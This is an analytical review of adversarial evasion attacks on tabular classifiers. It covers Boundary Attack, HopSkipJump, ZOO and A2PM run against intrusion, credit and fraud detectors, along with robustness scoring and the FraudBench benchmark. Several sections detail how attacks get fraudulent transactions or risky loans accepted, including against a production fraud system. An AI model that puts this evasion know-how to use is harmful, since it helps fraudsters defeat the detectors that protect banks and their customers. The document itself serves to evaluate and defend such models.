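In the targeted run, Boundary Attack made the detector classify all 737 attack rows as benign. After correction, the detector classified 90 as benign, 628 as their original class, and 19 as a different attack class. (The confusion matrix with these counts is captioned "untargeted", but the counts match the targeted run.) In HopSkipJump's targeted run, the detector still classified 356 rows as benign after correction, and the attack's rates imply that 58 others were classified as a different attack class.

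Silva and colleagues say the late correction caused examples to land in the wrong classes. The correction can't be the whole explanation, because about 98 of A2PM's targeted examples also landed in the wrong attack class, and A2PM's examples weren't corrected. A2PM returns its last attempt when it doesn't reach the target class, and many of those attempts had apparently still changed the label.

Late correction also made attacks fail on the neural network in Silva's dissertation, cutting the success rate of untargeted HopSkipJump from 100% to 0% and that of Boundary Attack from 81% to 0%. For future work, Silva and colleagues propose enforcing validity at each step of the attack, so that the search would at least use the same valid rows on which the attack is evaluated.

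A corrected row can still pair the UDP protocol with the state RST, although only TCP connections can be reset. The results don't show how many corrected examples have such a contradiction. Silva and colleagues also leave dependencies between features to future work.

### The distance adjustment

AURORA keeps off-type examples but reduces their weight in the results, using the distance between the original and altered rows. This is the Euclidean distance for scaled numeric features and the Hamming distance (the number of columns that changed) for one-hot groups.

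The tool compares the distance with a cutoff

$$T = 2C + \sum_{j}\lvert \mathrm{median}(X_j)\rvert$$

where $C$ is the number of categorical features and the sum runs over the numeric ones. Here the two categorical features contribute 4 and the scaled medians about 0.03, so $T$ is 4.03. Every categorical feature can change once without penalty.

If $x$ is the amount by which the distance exceeds $T$, AURORA multiplies the misclassification rate or the targeted success rate by

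$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x = 0 \\[2pt] 1 - \dfrac{0.9\,x}{T} & \text{if } 0 < x \le T \\[6pt] \dfrac{T}{20\,(x - T/2)} & \text{if } x > T \end{cases}$$

The last line is a simplified form of the published one. Uncorrected HopSkipJump had a distance of 147.22, so $x$ is 143.19 and the factor is 0.0014. That reduces its misclassification rate from 81.8% to 0.12%. Boundary Attack falls from 68.8% to 0.1%. The corrected attacks stay within the cutoff and keep their rates. (The results list an adjusted rate of 10.2% for corrected Boundary Attack, above its raw 9.4%. The formula can't raise a rate, and the confusion matrix confirms 94 changed labels, so the 10.2 is probably a slip.)

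The distance is a median over the successful examples, so each attack gets a single factor. If a few of HopSkipJump's 818 examples were valid, AURORA discounted them as heavily as the rest.

The adjustment also depends less on validity than its purpose suggests. Invalid values add 0.81 per violation to the distance in this experiment, but according to the paper's description, only once the distance already exceeds the cutoff. A row whose only change is from [1, 0, 0] to [0.6, 0.4, 0] has a Hamming distance of 2, the same as a valid change of category, and would count in full.

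The Hamming distance also ignores how far each column moved, which may explain why the two uncorrected attacks have identical median distances. If both attacks left nonzero values in every one-hot column, both would have reached the maximum count of changed columns. Silva and colleagues instead suggest that the medians converged because there were so many examples.

### A score of 73 for the wrong attacks

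AURORA's robustness score is 100 minus the average of three percentages: the adjusted targeted success rate, the adjusted misclassification rate, and the unadjusted relative loss of accuracy. The standard score uses the average of each percentage over all attacks, while the worst-case score uses the highest value of each percentage from any attack.

| Attacks in the evaluation | Standard score | Worst-case score |
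|---|---|---|
| A2PM and the corrected attacks | 65 | 13 |
| The original attacks | 83 | 73 |

On AURORA's scale, 13 means "not robust" and 73 means "robust". The model is the same in both rows.

The score of 13 is based on A2PM alone, with 84.53% targeted success, 89.2% misclassification and an accuracy loss of 88.62%. The score of 73 depends almost entirely on HopSkipJump's accuracy loss of 81.07%, which AURORA does not adjust. The two adjusted rates add only 0.14 and 0.12. If AURORA adjusted the accuracy loss as well, the score would rise to 99.9. Without any adjustment it would be 12, close to A2PM's score with valid rows.

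Silva and colleagues present the scores of 83 and 73 as an example of how a user could misjudge a model by testing it with unsuitable attacks, not as measures of the model's real robustness. The warning is fair, but the adjustment produces the reassuring number. A user who ran only the original attacks would see a score of 73 and the word "robust".

Neither 81.8% nor 0.12% is an evasion rate. The first includes invalid examples, which show little about what an intruder can do, since a flow in ten states at once will never reach the detector. The second multiplies the first by 0.0014 to give invalid examples less weight. But an attack that returns only impossible rows has not tested the model on possible ones, so the multiplication counts an unknown result as a success for the model. In this experiment, the corrected version of the same attack changed 42.9% of the labels with type-valid rows,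 so the adjusted figure was too low by a factor of more than 300.

Counting only the valid examples and treating the result as a minimum would be safer, since a better attack could find more. The worst-case score over type-valid attacks comes close to this, but the standard score doesn't because every failed attack raises it. The 65 includes ZOO's zeros. Without them, the average is about 54, which moves the model from "robust" to "moderately robust".

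### The same tool on a model with 17 features

Silva's dissertation includes an earlier CatBoost model on the same dataset, with 17 features and 100 attacked rows. The adjustment failed in the opposite direction on this model. The cutoff was 1,277,308 because the numeric features were unscaled and one of them had a huge median. Uncorrected HopSkipJump changed 76% of the labels at a distance of 802, and uncorrected Boundary Attack changed 73% at a distance of 474. Both distances were well below the cutoff, so AURORA left the rates unchanged, although correction reduced them to 5% and 9%. AURORA penalised only A2PM's single success, which was type-valid but changed the numeric features by a lot.

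That model's worst-case score was 48, which depended on the uncorrected examples. With only the corrected attacks and A2PM, the score would be 94. Silva concludes that the adjustment depends heavily on the cutoff, and acknowledges that scaling the data changes it.

A2PM's results vary just as much. It changed 89.2% of the labels on the model with four features and 1% on the model with 17 features. The two experiments also differ in their samples and settings, but the number of features probably matters a great deal. Half of the four features are categorical, so a new protocol or state can easily decide the prediction, while the model with 17 features has more unchanged values that still support the original class.

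A2PM was also the only attack with hand-picked settings. Silva and colleagues gave it limits for the numeric features and an 80% probability of changing the categorical ones, while the other attacks ran with their defaults. Two of the four researchers, Vitorino and Praça, helped develop A2PM. Its lead over HopSkipJump may shrink if someone tunes HopSkipJump with the same care, for example by giving each column its own range.

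The experiment has no simple baseline to show how hard the four-feature model is to fool. There are only about ten states and a few protocols, so an attacker could try every combination for each row and leave the bytes and packet gaps unchanged. If that alone flipped most of the 1,000 predictions, A2PM's 89.2% would be due more to the model's small number of features than to the search method.

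## Type corrections inside the attack on an XGBoost credit model

Silva and colleagues left validity checks at each step of the attack to future work, but Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues had already tried them in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021). They counted the values of the wrong type that Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and ZOO produced on an XGBoost credit model, then changed the attacks to correct such values during the search. They report that all three attacks still succeeded on every row. When Silva and colleagues corrected values only at the end, nearly half of the predictions that HopSkipJump had flipped were no longer flipped.

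### The loan data and the model

German Credit describes 1,000 loan applications, 300 of which are classed as too risky. SCI2S's *German Credit data set*, a summary from a research group at the University of Granada, lists 7 integer features, 13 categorical features and no real-valued ones. One-hot encoding turned the categorical features into 54 columns, making 61 columns with the integer features. A valid row therefore contains only whole numbers, and any fraction an attack leaves has the wrong type.

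The dataset contains no fraud, so Cartella and colleagues treated the risky applications as fraudulent. They counted an attack as successful if the model accepted one of these applications after the attack altered it.

They trained the model on 560 applications, used 140 as a validation set to choose the decision threshold, and kept 300 for testing. The decision threshold applies to the model's final risk score, between 0 and 1, and is unrelated to the thresholds inside the trees. They chose the threshold with the best F2 score, which combines precision and recall (the share of risky applications the model catches) but gives recall more weight. The model therefore rejects every application with a risk score above 0.192. Adjusting the threshold raised recall on the validation set from 38.1% to 95.2% and lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 60.0%.

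The attacks started from the 82 risky applications in the test set that the model correctly rejected. Only 42.5% of the model's rejections were correct, so it rejected about 193 of the 300 applications in total.

### Five configurations

The attacks came from ART, the same library that AURORA uses. Cartella and colleagues added their changes one at a time:

| Configuration | Success, all three attacks | Off-type values, Boundary Attack | Off-type values, HopSkipJump | Off-type values, ZOO |
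|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unmodified attacks | 0% | – | – | – |
| 2. Correct decision threshold | 100% | 47.6% | 87.0% | 1.6% |
| 3. Type corrections added | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. Weighted distance added | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5. Non-editable fields fixed | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the first row come from ART's assumption that the model accepts any application with a risk below 0.5, not from gradients. An attack that started at 0.7 would stop just below 0.5, where the real model still rejects the application. ART would treat an application at 0.275 as accepted before the attack had changed anything. Boundary Attack, which uses no gradient, failed as completely as ZOO did.

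This mistake is easy to miss. Someone who saw only the first row might conclude that XGBoost resists all three attacks, and could plausibly attribute this to the flatness of trees.

### A new loss for ZOO

For Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, it was enough to replace the label that the attack sees. ZOO also needed a new loss, because its original one, a difference of two log-probabilities, reaches its floor as soon as the probability of fraud falls to 0.5. Cartella and colleagues replaced it with

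$$\max\{M_1 - \tau,\; -\nu\}$$

where $M_1$ is the probability of fraud, $\tau$ is the decision threshold, here 0.192, and $\nu$ sets the floor and is usually 0.

In one of the paper's examples, an applicant had a risk of 0.275. The logarithms in the original loss give −0.97, which is below the floor of 0, so the loss is already 0. Small changes to the row leave it at 0, so the finite differences are zero even if a probe crosses a threshold in the trees. The new loss is 0.083 and can still fall. A zero estimate on a tree ensemble can therefore come from a misplaced floor in the loss as well as from a flat cell.

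The new loss also drops the logarithms, which Chen and colleagues had called essential for neural networks because their probabilities are often so skewed that one class dominates the other. Without the logarithms, the same change in the summed tree output moves the loss about four times less at a risk of 0.95 than at 0.275. Subtracting the log-odds of 0.192 from the original difference would have corrected the threshold and kept the logarithms. ZOO succeeded on all 82 rows, so the simpler loss was evidently good enough here.

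### How many values were off-type

Cartella and colleagues call off-type values unrealistic. The rates they report for these values come from the second configuration, but they don't state the denominator. It can't be the 82 rows, because no whole number of rows out of 82 gives 1.6% or 87.0%.

If the denominator was all 61 columns, ZOO left an average of one value of the wrong type per application, Boundary Attack about 29 and HopSkipJump about 53. That fits how the attacks work, since ZOO changes few columns at a time and HopSkipJump changes many. If the denominator was instead the number of changed values, nearly all of ZOO's changes would have been whole numbers without any correction, which seems unlikely.

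On the first reading, almost every example ZOO found could be invalid even though only 1.6% of the values were off-type. A single off-type value makes a row invalid, and the about 80 such values could be spread over nearly all 82 rows. The share of invalid rows would have been more useful than the share of invalid values.

### The correction rules

Whenever an attack changes a row, the modified code applies one rule per column or one-hot group:

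| Type | Correction of a value $x$ |
|---|---|
| Boolean | 0 if $x \le 0.5$, otherwise 1 |
| Integer | Nearest whole number |
| Positive integer | Nearest whole number, or 0 if $x$ is negative |
| Positive real | $x$, or 0 if $x$ is negative |
| One-hot group | 1 for the largest column, 0 for the others |

The user has to supply a list of the features of each type. "Positive" includes 0 in these rules.

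The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the data, lists four codes for the status of the applicant's checking account: A11 for a negative balance, A12 for a balance of 0 to under 200 Deutschmarks, A13 for at least 200 Deutschmarks or a year of salary payments, and A14 for no checking account. An applicant with code A12 has the row [0, 1, 0, 0]. If an attack changes this to [0, 0.8, 0.1, 0.6], the second column is still the largest and the correction restores A12. If the attack changes it to [0, 0.5, 0.1, 0.6], the fourth column is the largest and the correction gives [0, 0, 0, 1], which is A14.

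ZOO made this switch, from A12 to A14, for the applicant with a risk of 0.275. It changed nothing else, and the risk fell to 0.127, so the model accepted the application.

Having no checking account makes a borrower look safer here, which is odd. The listed meaning of the code may be wrong, because the UCI Machine Learning Repository notes errors in German Credit's coding information and offers a corrected version called South German Credit. A type correction can guarantee that a row has exactly one account status, but the reader still has to know what that status means.

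The rules also set no upper limits, and the only lower limit is 0. According to SCI2S, loans in the data run from 4 to 72 months, but a loan of 0 or 500 months would pass the correction. The 0% in the table therefore applies only to the types of the values.

### Why the search keeps its successes

With correction inside the loop, the order of events is:

1. The attack proposes a change to the row.
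2. The code corrects the types.
3. The model scores the corrected row.
4. The attack uses that result to decide what to do next.

Late correction moves the second step to the end, after the last query, so the attack never learns whether the corrected row works.

In the version of the loan model with a threshold at 3 late payments, rounding 2.99 to 3 after the attack had finished undid the flip. An attack that corrects values inside the loop also rounds 2.99 to 3, but it then queries the model, gets a rejection and keeps searching. If a later proposal falls below 2.5, the attack rounds it to 2, which the bank accepts.

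Type correction also helps binary search. On the line from (3, 30, 0) to (0, 40, 1) in the original loan model, the uncorrected search ended at (2.499, 31.67, 0.167). Correcting types before each query turns that point into (2, 31.67, 0), a valid row that the bank accepts. Income can be a fraction in that model, so only the other two values change.

Even so, the 100% success rate for Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump is not very informative. Both attacks start from a row that the model already accepts, and can fall back on it if they find nothing closer. The model accepted about 107 of the 300 test applications. Any of these could be the starting row, and an attack that returned it unchanged would count as a success. Cartella and colleagues mention an improved way of choosing the starting row but don't describe it.

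What matters for these two attacks is how close they get, and the paper gives no distances. It does count changes to the ten features that the researchers assumed a human clerk would check. In configuration 3, Boundary Attack changed 592 of these fields and HopSkipJump 554. Over 82 applications that is about seven of the ten fields each, which is closer to submitting a different application than to editing the old one. ZOO changed 159, or about two per application. (If the counts are of encoded columns instead of original features, a switch of category counts twice.)

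ZOO's 100% is stronger evidence, because ZOO starts from the rejected row and has to search for an accepted one itself. But the paper doesn't include a run with late correction for comparison. The comparison with AURORA involves different datasets and models, so it can't show how much of the difference is due to the timing of the correction.

### When correction cancels every step

Correction inside the loop can also stop an attack from moving at all. Suppose ZOO moves late payments by 0.1 per update, as in the loan example, where it got from 3 to 2.4 in six updates. With correction after every update, 2.9 becomes 3, and the next update starts from 3 again. The attack can repeat this for as long as it likes. In general, if $r$ rounds to the nearest whole number and $k$ is a whole number, then

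$$r(k + s) = k \quad \text{whenever } |s| < 0.5$$

so any step shorter than half a unit is lost.

One-hot groups are even harder for an attack that changes one column at a time. Starting from [0, 1, 0, 0], raising the last column to 0.9 doesn't change the category because the second column is still larger; the last column would have to exceed 1. Lowering the second column to 0.1 doesn't change the category either, because it is still the largest. Switching to A14 requires either a very large change in one column or changes in two columns that both remain in place until the correction compares them.

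The finite differences can vanish for the same reason. If the code corrects the probes too, a probe at 3.0001 late payments becomes 3, and so does one at 2.9999. The function the attack queries is then flat around every whole number, so ZOO would estimate a gradient of zero even for a neural network whose true gradient is nonzero. HopSkipJump has a similar problem when it samples on a small sphere around a valid row, because every sample rounds back to that row and gets the same label.

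A simple fix is to keep two copies of the row. The attack updates an uncorrected copy, and the code makes a corrected copy for the model to score. A value in the uncorrected copy can then move from 3 to 2.4 in steps of 0.1, while the model receives 3 until the value passes 2.5 and 2 after that. Longer steps also work if they are at least one unit for an integer column and a full switch for a one-hot group.

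Cartella and colleagues don't discuss stalling, but their code must have avoided it somehow, since ZOO succeeded on every row in configurations 3 to 5. They say that corrections happen whenever a potential adversarial row changes, but they don't say whether the probes count as such rows or whether the uncorrected values survive from one update to the next.

### How ZOO could have worked on XGBoost

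ZOO barely lowered XGBoost's accuracy on most of Rajhans and Khawarey's security datasets, and it had no effect on the CatBoost detector of Silva and colleagues. Here it fooled XGBoost in all 82 attempts, with and without type corrections. So ZOO can fool boosted trees, and some difference in the settings must affect whether it succeeds.

Step size is the most obvious possible explanation. With the published step of 0.0001, German Credit should be close to the worst case. Its values are all whole numbers, and the thresholds in the one-hot columns were probably at 0.5, because the paper predates the XGBoost version that made histogram splitting the default. Cartella and colleagues don't report the step they used or the scale of the features.

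Implementations differ a lot on this setting. The default step in Holistic AI's *holisticai.robustness.attackers.ZooAttack*, for instance, is 0.2, or 2,000 times the published value. If the columns are scaled from 0 to 1, this step covers about 3,600 Deutschmarks of credit or 13 months of the loan's duration, enough to cross many thresholds. In a one-hot column, a step of 0.2 from 0 or 1 would still not reach a threshold at 0.5.

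ZOO could find the switch from A12 to A14 only if probing a one-hot column changed the model's output. Either the step in that column was at least 0.5, or the trees had thresholds so close to 0 or 1 that even a tiny step crossed them. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

Two other conditions probably helped once ZOO had a direction. Its perturbations had no size limit, whereas the 0.3 standard deviations that Rajhans and Khawarey allowed are too small to move a 0/1 column past 0.5. Some applications also needed only a small change in risk. The application with a risk of 0.275 needed a reduction of 0.083, and changing a single category could shift the risk by 0.148. Neither condition can explain where the direction came from, because allowing larger perturbations doesn't change a gradient estimate of zero.

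Other gaps make the experiment hard to repeat. Cartella and colleagues report no query counts, learning rate or repeated runs. They mention similar results on a public fraud dataset and a confidential one but give no figures for either. The reported evidence therefore comes from 82 applications in a single split of a small dataset.

### Fields the applicant can't edit

Configuration 5 adds a mask with one entry per feature, 1 if the applicant can change it and 0 if not. After each modification, the code restores the original value wherever the mask is 0. Cartella and colleagues set the mask to 0 for credit history, personal status and sex, other debtors or guarantors, and age. In configuration 4, the attacks had changed these four features 63 times (Boundary Attack), 159 times (HopSkipJump) and 37 times (ZOO). With the mask, the counts fell to 0 and the success rate stayed at 100%.

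For each of the 82 rejected applicants, some combination of values for the remaining 16 features got the loan approved. This result is slightly more informative about the model than the earlier success rates, because the attack can no longer rely on copying another customer's accepted application, which usually has a different age or credit history.

The mask's usefulness depends on choosing the right features to fix. The researchers left the checking account editable, although a bank can look up an account it holds. The current documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox describes a similar mask for one of the library's gradient-based attacks, where the user also decides which features to fix.

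Masks also work poorly for features that the system calculates. A fraudster can't edit "average spending over 30 days" directly, but can change it by making a purchase. If the mask fixes that column, the attack leaves out the purchase's effect on the score through that feature, and if the mask leaves the column free, the attack can set it to any value. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023), from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, separates the raw fields that an attacker can manipulate from the engineered features that the model receives, and carries each attack from one to the other.

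### A distance that counts what a clerk would notice

Configurations 4 and 5 also use a weighted distance, meant to steer the attacks away from fields that a human is likely to check:

$$\Big\| p\,\big(\alpha h + \beta\,[(1-h)(1-v) + hv]\big) \Big\|$$

Here $p$ is the change to each feature, $h$ is 1 for a checked feature and 0 otherwise, and $v$ is the feature's importance to the model. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both between 0 and 1, set how much the two considerations count.

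With both constants at 0.5, a change to a checked feature of importance 0.9 has a weight of 0.95, and one of importance 0.1 has a weight of 0.55. For unchecked features the order reverses, with a weight of 0.05 at an importance of 0.9 and 0.45 at 0.1. The cheapest changes are therefore to features that matter to the model but that nobody looks at. (These constants are only an illustration, as the paper doesn't give its own.)

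LowProFool, an earlier attack also in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, weights changes by importance too, but it needs loss gradients, so it can't run directly on XGBoost.

The number of changed fields that a clerk would check fell most for Boundary Attack:

| Attack | Type corrections only | With weighted distance | With fixed fields too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 592 | 214 | 228 |
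| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 | 153 |

According to Cartella and colleagues, the values in the last column increase slightly because an attack that can't change four of the features has to rely more on the rest. The value for HopSkipJump decreases instead, perhaps because some of the fixed fields were also on the clerk's list, or perhaps by chance.

The slides from the Cartella and colleagues talk show reductions of 64%, 16% and 16% beside the counts in the last column, but those percentages belong to the previous column. The counts in the last column give reductions of 61%, 25% and 4%, so almost none of the benefit remained for ZOO once the four fields were fixed.

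Scaling also affects this distance. Credit amounts in the data range from 250 to 18,424 Deutschmarks. If that column was unscaled and had the same weight as the others, changing the amount by 2 Deutschmarks would add more to the distance than changing the loan purpose, which would have strongly pushed the attacks toward switching categories instead of adjusting amounts.

### A test on a production system

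The last experiment used a fraud detection system in production. For confidentiality, Cartella and colleagues report only the outcome. They submitted 44 fraudulent transactions that they had altered using a surrogate model. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original transaction, and it accepted 6 of the 44 (13.6%) without a human check.

That rate is far below the 100% on the credit model, as expected when the attacked model isn't the one that makes the decision. It is also imprecise, because with only 44 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 27%. The paper has no control group of transactions with random valid edits, so it is unclear how many of the 35 lower scores came from the attack's choice of changes, and how many would have followed from almost any change to a transaction that the system had already found suspicious.

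## FraudBench: attacks with and without validity rules on fraud data

The German Credit experiment did not show how much it matters whether an attack corrects values during the search or only afterwards. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared the same attack on financial data without validity rules, with a validity check afterwards, and with the rules inside the attack. But it tested the last version only on models with a neural component, not on XGBoost alone.

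### Data, models and protocols

The benchmark uses four public datasets:

- CCFD: 284,807 card payments, 0.17% of them fraudulent. The features are anonymised mixtures of the original columns.
- IEEE-CIS: 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% fraudulent.
- LCLD: 1,340,968 loans from Lending Club, 20% of which ended in default.
- Sparkov: 1,296,675 simulated card payments, 0.6% fraudulent.

Zeng and colleagues drew a 10% sample of each dataset, used a fifth of each sample for testing, and repeated the experiments with three random seeds. A CCFD test set therefore has only about ten fraudulent payments, and the CCFD scores vary widely between seeds.

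The models are XGBoost, a neural network with two hidden layers, and a mixed ensemble that averages the probabilities from these two and a logistic regression. There are three ways of evaluating an attack:

- Protocol A applies no validity rules. Any row within the perturbation budget counts.
- Protocol B takes the rows from Protocol A and checks their validity after the attack.
- Protocol C applies rules during the attack. Its first version, C1, repairs the row after every step. The second, C2, also stops the attack from changing fields that a fraudster couldn't change, such as credit-bureau records.

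The L-infinity budget is 0.1. Numeric columns are standardised and one-hot columns are not, so an attack can move a numeric feature by 0.1 standard deviations and a one-hot column from 0 to 0.1 or from 1 to 0.9.

The main measure is PR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of flagged rows that are fraudulent) against recall. A perfect model scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of positive cases, which is 0.2 on LCLD and 0.006 on Sparkov. The same score can therefore be poor on one dataset and good on another.

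### What the rules enforce

Protocol C1 doesn't repair every rule that the validity check tests:

| Dataset | Type rules | Other rules | Main repair in C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | none | none | none, Protocol C not run |
| IEEE-CIS | one-hot groups, such as card type | amounts and counts can't be negative | one-hot groups |
| LCLD | one-hot group for the loan term | instalment formula, inequalities between columns | instalment |
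| Sparkov | one-hot groups for state, category and gender | ranges for amount, city population and location | one-hot groups |

The instalment on LCLD must equal

$$\frac{L\,r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t - 1}$$

where $L$ is the loan amount, $r$ the monthly interest rate and $t$ the term in months. A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months costs 332.14 a month. If an attack raises the loan to 10,100 and leaves the instalment alone, the row is invalid. C1 overwrites the instalment with 335.46. This is a repair of a relation, not of a type. It also comes after the step that enforces the budget, so the instalment can end up slightly outside it.

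The one-hot repair is the largest-column rule from German Credit. With a budget of 0.1, the attack can never change a category under this rule, because it can turn [0, 1, 0] into at most [0.1, 0.9, 0.1], where the second column is still the largest. C1 therefore leaves the categories unchanged on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. A real fraudster could pick another merchant category, but that would change two columns by 1 each, ten times the budget.

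None of the rules Zeng and colleagues list requires a whole number. A count of 2.49 passes because it isn't negative, so some of the rows they call feasible may still contain fractional counts. At this budget, rounding would restore the original value of any count with a standard deviation below 5.

### A gradient attack that can't move XGBoost

The benchmark's gradient attack is CAPGD (Constrained Adaptive PGD), which *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) introduced for neural networks. It subtracts a penalty from the loss for each broken rule. For example, if the rule is that a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts, the penalty is the number of excess open accounts. The attack follows the gradient of this penalized loss, starting with a step of twice the budget and halving the step when the loss stops improving.

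XGBoost has no gradient for this update to use. The penalties do, but a valid starting row has no penalty to reduce. Zeng and colleagues describe their CAPGD results on XGBoost as "clean-reference or no-op rows", meaning that the attack did nothing and the score is the model's ordinary score. They don't accept these results as estimates of robustness. Djilani and colleagues instead enter "N/A" for CAPGD on XGBoost and random forests.

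The label matters because a no-op row has the same PR-AUC before and after the attack, which looks like an excellent result. ZOO's near-zero effect on XGBoost in the security datasets looked similar, but that failure was harder to recognise because the attack had made hundreds of queries per row.

Zeng and colleagues therefore attack trees with Square Attack and, for a partial check, HopSkipJump, neither of which needs the model's gradient. Square Attack had also fooled XGBoost in Rajhans and Khawarey's experiments, where ZOO failed. The benchmark doesn't include a smoothed copy of the trees, which would have allowed a gradient attack as well.

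### XGBoost under Protocols A and B

The table gives the average PR-AUC under Square Attack. The last column is the share of attacked XGBoost rows that passed the validity check.

| Dataset | XGBoost, A | XGBoost, B | Neural network, A | Neural network, B | Valid rows, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 100% |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.037 | 0.548 | 0.109 | 0.432 | 3.2% |
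| LCLD | 0.179 | 0.360 | 0.121 | 0.305 | 24.3% |
| Sparkov | 0.109 | 0.678 | 0.003 | 0.625 | 19.5% |

Without validity rules, Square Attack reduced XGBoost to about the level of random ranking on IEEE-CIS and slightly below it on LCLD. On Sparkov, XGBoost stayed well above random, while the neural network fell below random.

HopSkipJump gave similar results on two datasets, where XGBoost's PR-AUC was 0.060 on IEEE-CIS (two seeds) and 0.185 on LCLD (one seed). On CCFD, the PR-AUC was 0.002 under HopSkipJump and 0.774 under Square Attack. Zeng and colleagues don't explain the gap. HopSkipJump normally has no fixed budget, so it may have moved the CCFD payments much farther than 0.1. If so, the 0.774 is due more to Square Attack's small budget than to any strength of the model.

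The ranking of the models changes with the protocol. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network is best and XGBoost worst under A, and the order reverses under B. On LCLD, XGBoost is best under A and the mixed ensemble is best under B, though only by 0.367 to 0.360. XGBoost is best under both protocols on CCFD and Sparkov.

These changes probably have little to do with resistance to valid attacks. According to the paper, Protocol B removes invalid rows before it computes the score, but the code apparently replaces them with the original rows. When CAPGD attacked the neural network on IEEE-CIS, the share of valid rows was 0.000, so removing the invalid ones would have left nothing to compute a PR-AUC from. Yet the PR-AUC under Protocol B was still 0.433, exactly the score without an attack. Sparkov has the same pattern, with 0.626 in both cases. On LCLD, the valid share under Protocol B is 0.998, whereas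 it would be 1 if only valid rows were kept. Presumably 0.2% of the original loans fail the check themselves.

If Square Attack's results went through the same code, about 97% of the rows behind XGBoost's 0.548 on IEEE-CIS are unattacked transactions. In that case, the reversal means XGBoost is the better fraud detector on ordinary data but the worse one under an unrestricted attack. The paper doesn't report XGBoost's clean PR-AUC, which would show whether this explanation is right.

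### Rules inside the attack

Protocol C used CAPGD, so its main results are for the neural network. The last three columns show the average number, across seeds, of changed predictions whose rows also passed the validity check.

| Dataset | PR-AUC, A | PR-AUC, C1 | PR-AUC, C2 | Valid flips, A | Valid flips, C1 | Valid flips, C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.412 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
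| LCLD | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.005 | 0.440 | 0.501 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

LCLD is the paper's main example. Checking validity after the attack left 3.7 successes, while enforcing the rules during the attack produced 2,832.3. A low count after filtering may therefore mean merely that the attack was bad at producing valid rows. The contrast is partly artificial because the published CAPGD already has a repair step that recomputes any column defined by a formula, which would include the instalment. Zeng and colleagues call the attack in Protocols A and B "unmodified", but it can only have been unconstrained if they left the list of rules empty, in which case C1 restores part of the original attack.

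Sparkov comes closest to isolating the effect of a type rule, because C1 repairs only its one-hot groups and every row was valid afterwards. The repair raised the neural network's PR-AUC under attack from 0.005 to 0.440, compared with 0.626 without an attack, so about 70% of the drop had depended on fractional categories. On IEEE-CIS the same repair hardly changed the score, which suggests that altering the numeric columns was enough for the attack to succeed there. But only 45.3% of the repaired IEEE-CIS rows were valid. The others must have broken a different rule, probably the one against negative amounts and counts.

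The effects are harder to separate on LCLD. Dividing C1's 2,071 valid flips by their share of all flips, 73.2%, gives about 2,829 flips in total, nearly the same as in C2. Freezing the fields outside the borrower's control therefore barely changed the total. It only removed invalid rows, perhaps because the frozen fields include the account counts that must satisfy an inequality. Zeng and colleagues treat validity and the attacker's capability as separate questions, but here the limit on capability also worked as a validity rule. The paper has no run with frozen fields and no repairs, which would show how much freezing and repairs each contribute.

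It is also unclear whether the code repairs the one-hot group for the loan term. C1's main repair on LCLD doesn't cover this group, and fractional values in it should have made nearly every row invalid, yet 77.6% passed the check. Either the code also repairs the term or the check tolerates small fractions. The published tables give only the joint result, but the benchmark's result files record which rules each row broke, so a breakdown by type, range and relation should be possible.

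### Evidence for trees from other studies

XGBoost has no Protocol C result because Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack only under A and B. The mixed ensemble, which contains XGBoost, has scores labelled C2, such as 0.030 on IEEE-CIS. They don't explain how a gradient attack worked on a model with a tree component, or why it was so much more effective there than against the neural network alone.

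In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) attacked random forests, one of them trained on a different version of the Lending Club data. They didn't run their gradient attack on the forests because forests have no gradient to follow. An attack that ignored the validity rules fooled the Lending Club forest on 11.86% of the loans, but none of those rows was valid. A search that took the rules into account found valid adversarial examples for 41.51%. On a phishing dataset, the figures were 8.50% and 31.89%. The two attacks use different algorithms, so the rules alone don't explain the difference. Still, the Lending Club forest was clearly vulnerable to valid examples, even though filtering out invalid rows would have left the first attack with no successes.

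The closest result for XGBoost is from Djilani and colleagues. Their constraint-aware search fooled XGBoost on most of the positive LCLD cases it had identified correctly. They allowed an attack distance of 0.5 and used 28 features, so their result can't replace the missing FraudBench one. But given their result, XGBoost's 0.360 under Protocol B is likely too optimistic.

### Input validation as a defence

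Zeng and colleagues tested a defence they call input validation. It clips numeric values more than three standard deviations from the mean and passes every row to the model, rejecting none. With a budget of 0.1, an attack can trigger the clipping only for values that were already at least 2.9 standard deviations from the mean. A one-hot column at 0.9 is unaffected because the clipping applies only to numeric values.

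The PR-AUC under attack, for the neural network only, was:

| Dataset | Protocol | No defence | Input validation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | A | 0.598 | 0.572 | 0.580 |
| IEEE-CIS | C2 | 0.412 | 0.367 | 0.453 |
| LCLD | C2 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| Sparkov | C2 | 0.501 | 0.326 | 0.577 |

Clipping never helped and hurt considerably on Sparkov, possibly because unusually large payments are a sign of fraud and clipping makes them look more ordinary. Adversarial training did best on the three datasets with validity rules. The table has only one protocol per dataset, so it can't show whether the ranking of defences depends on the protocol.

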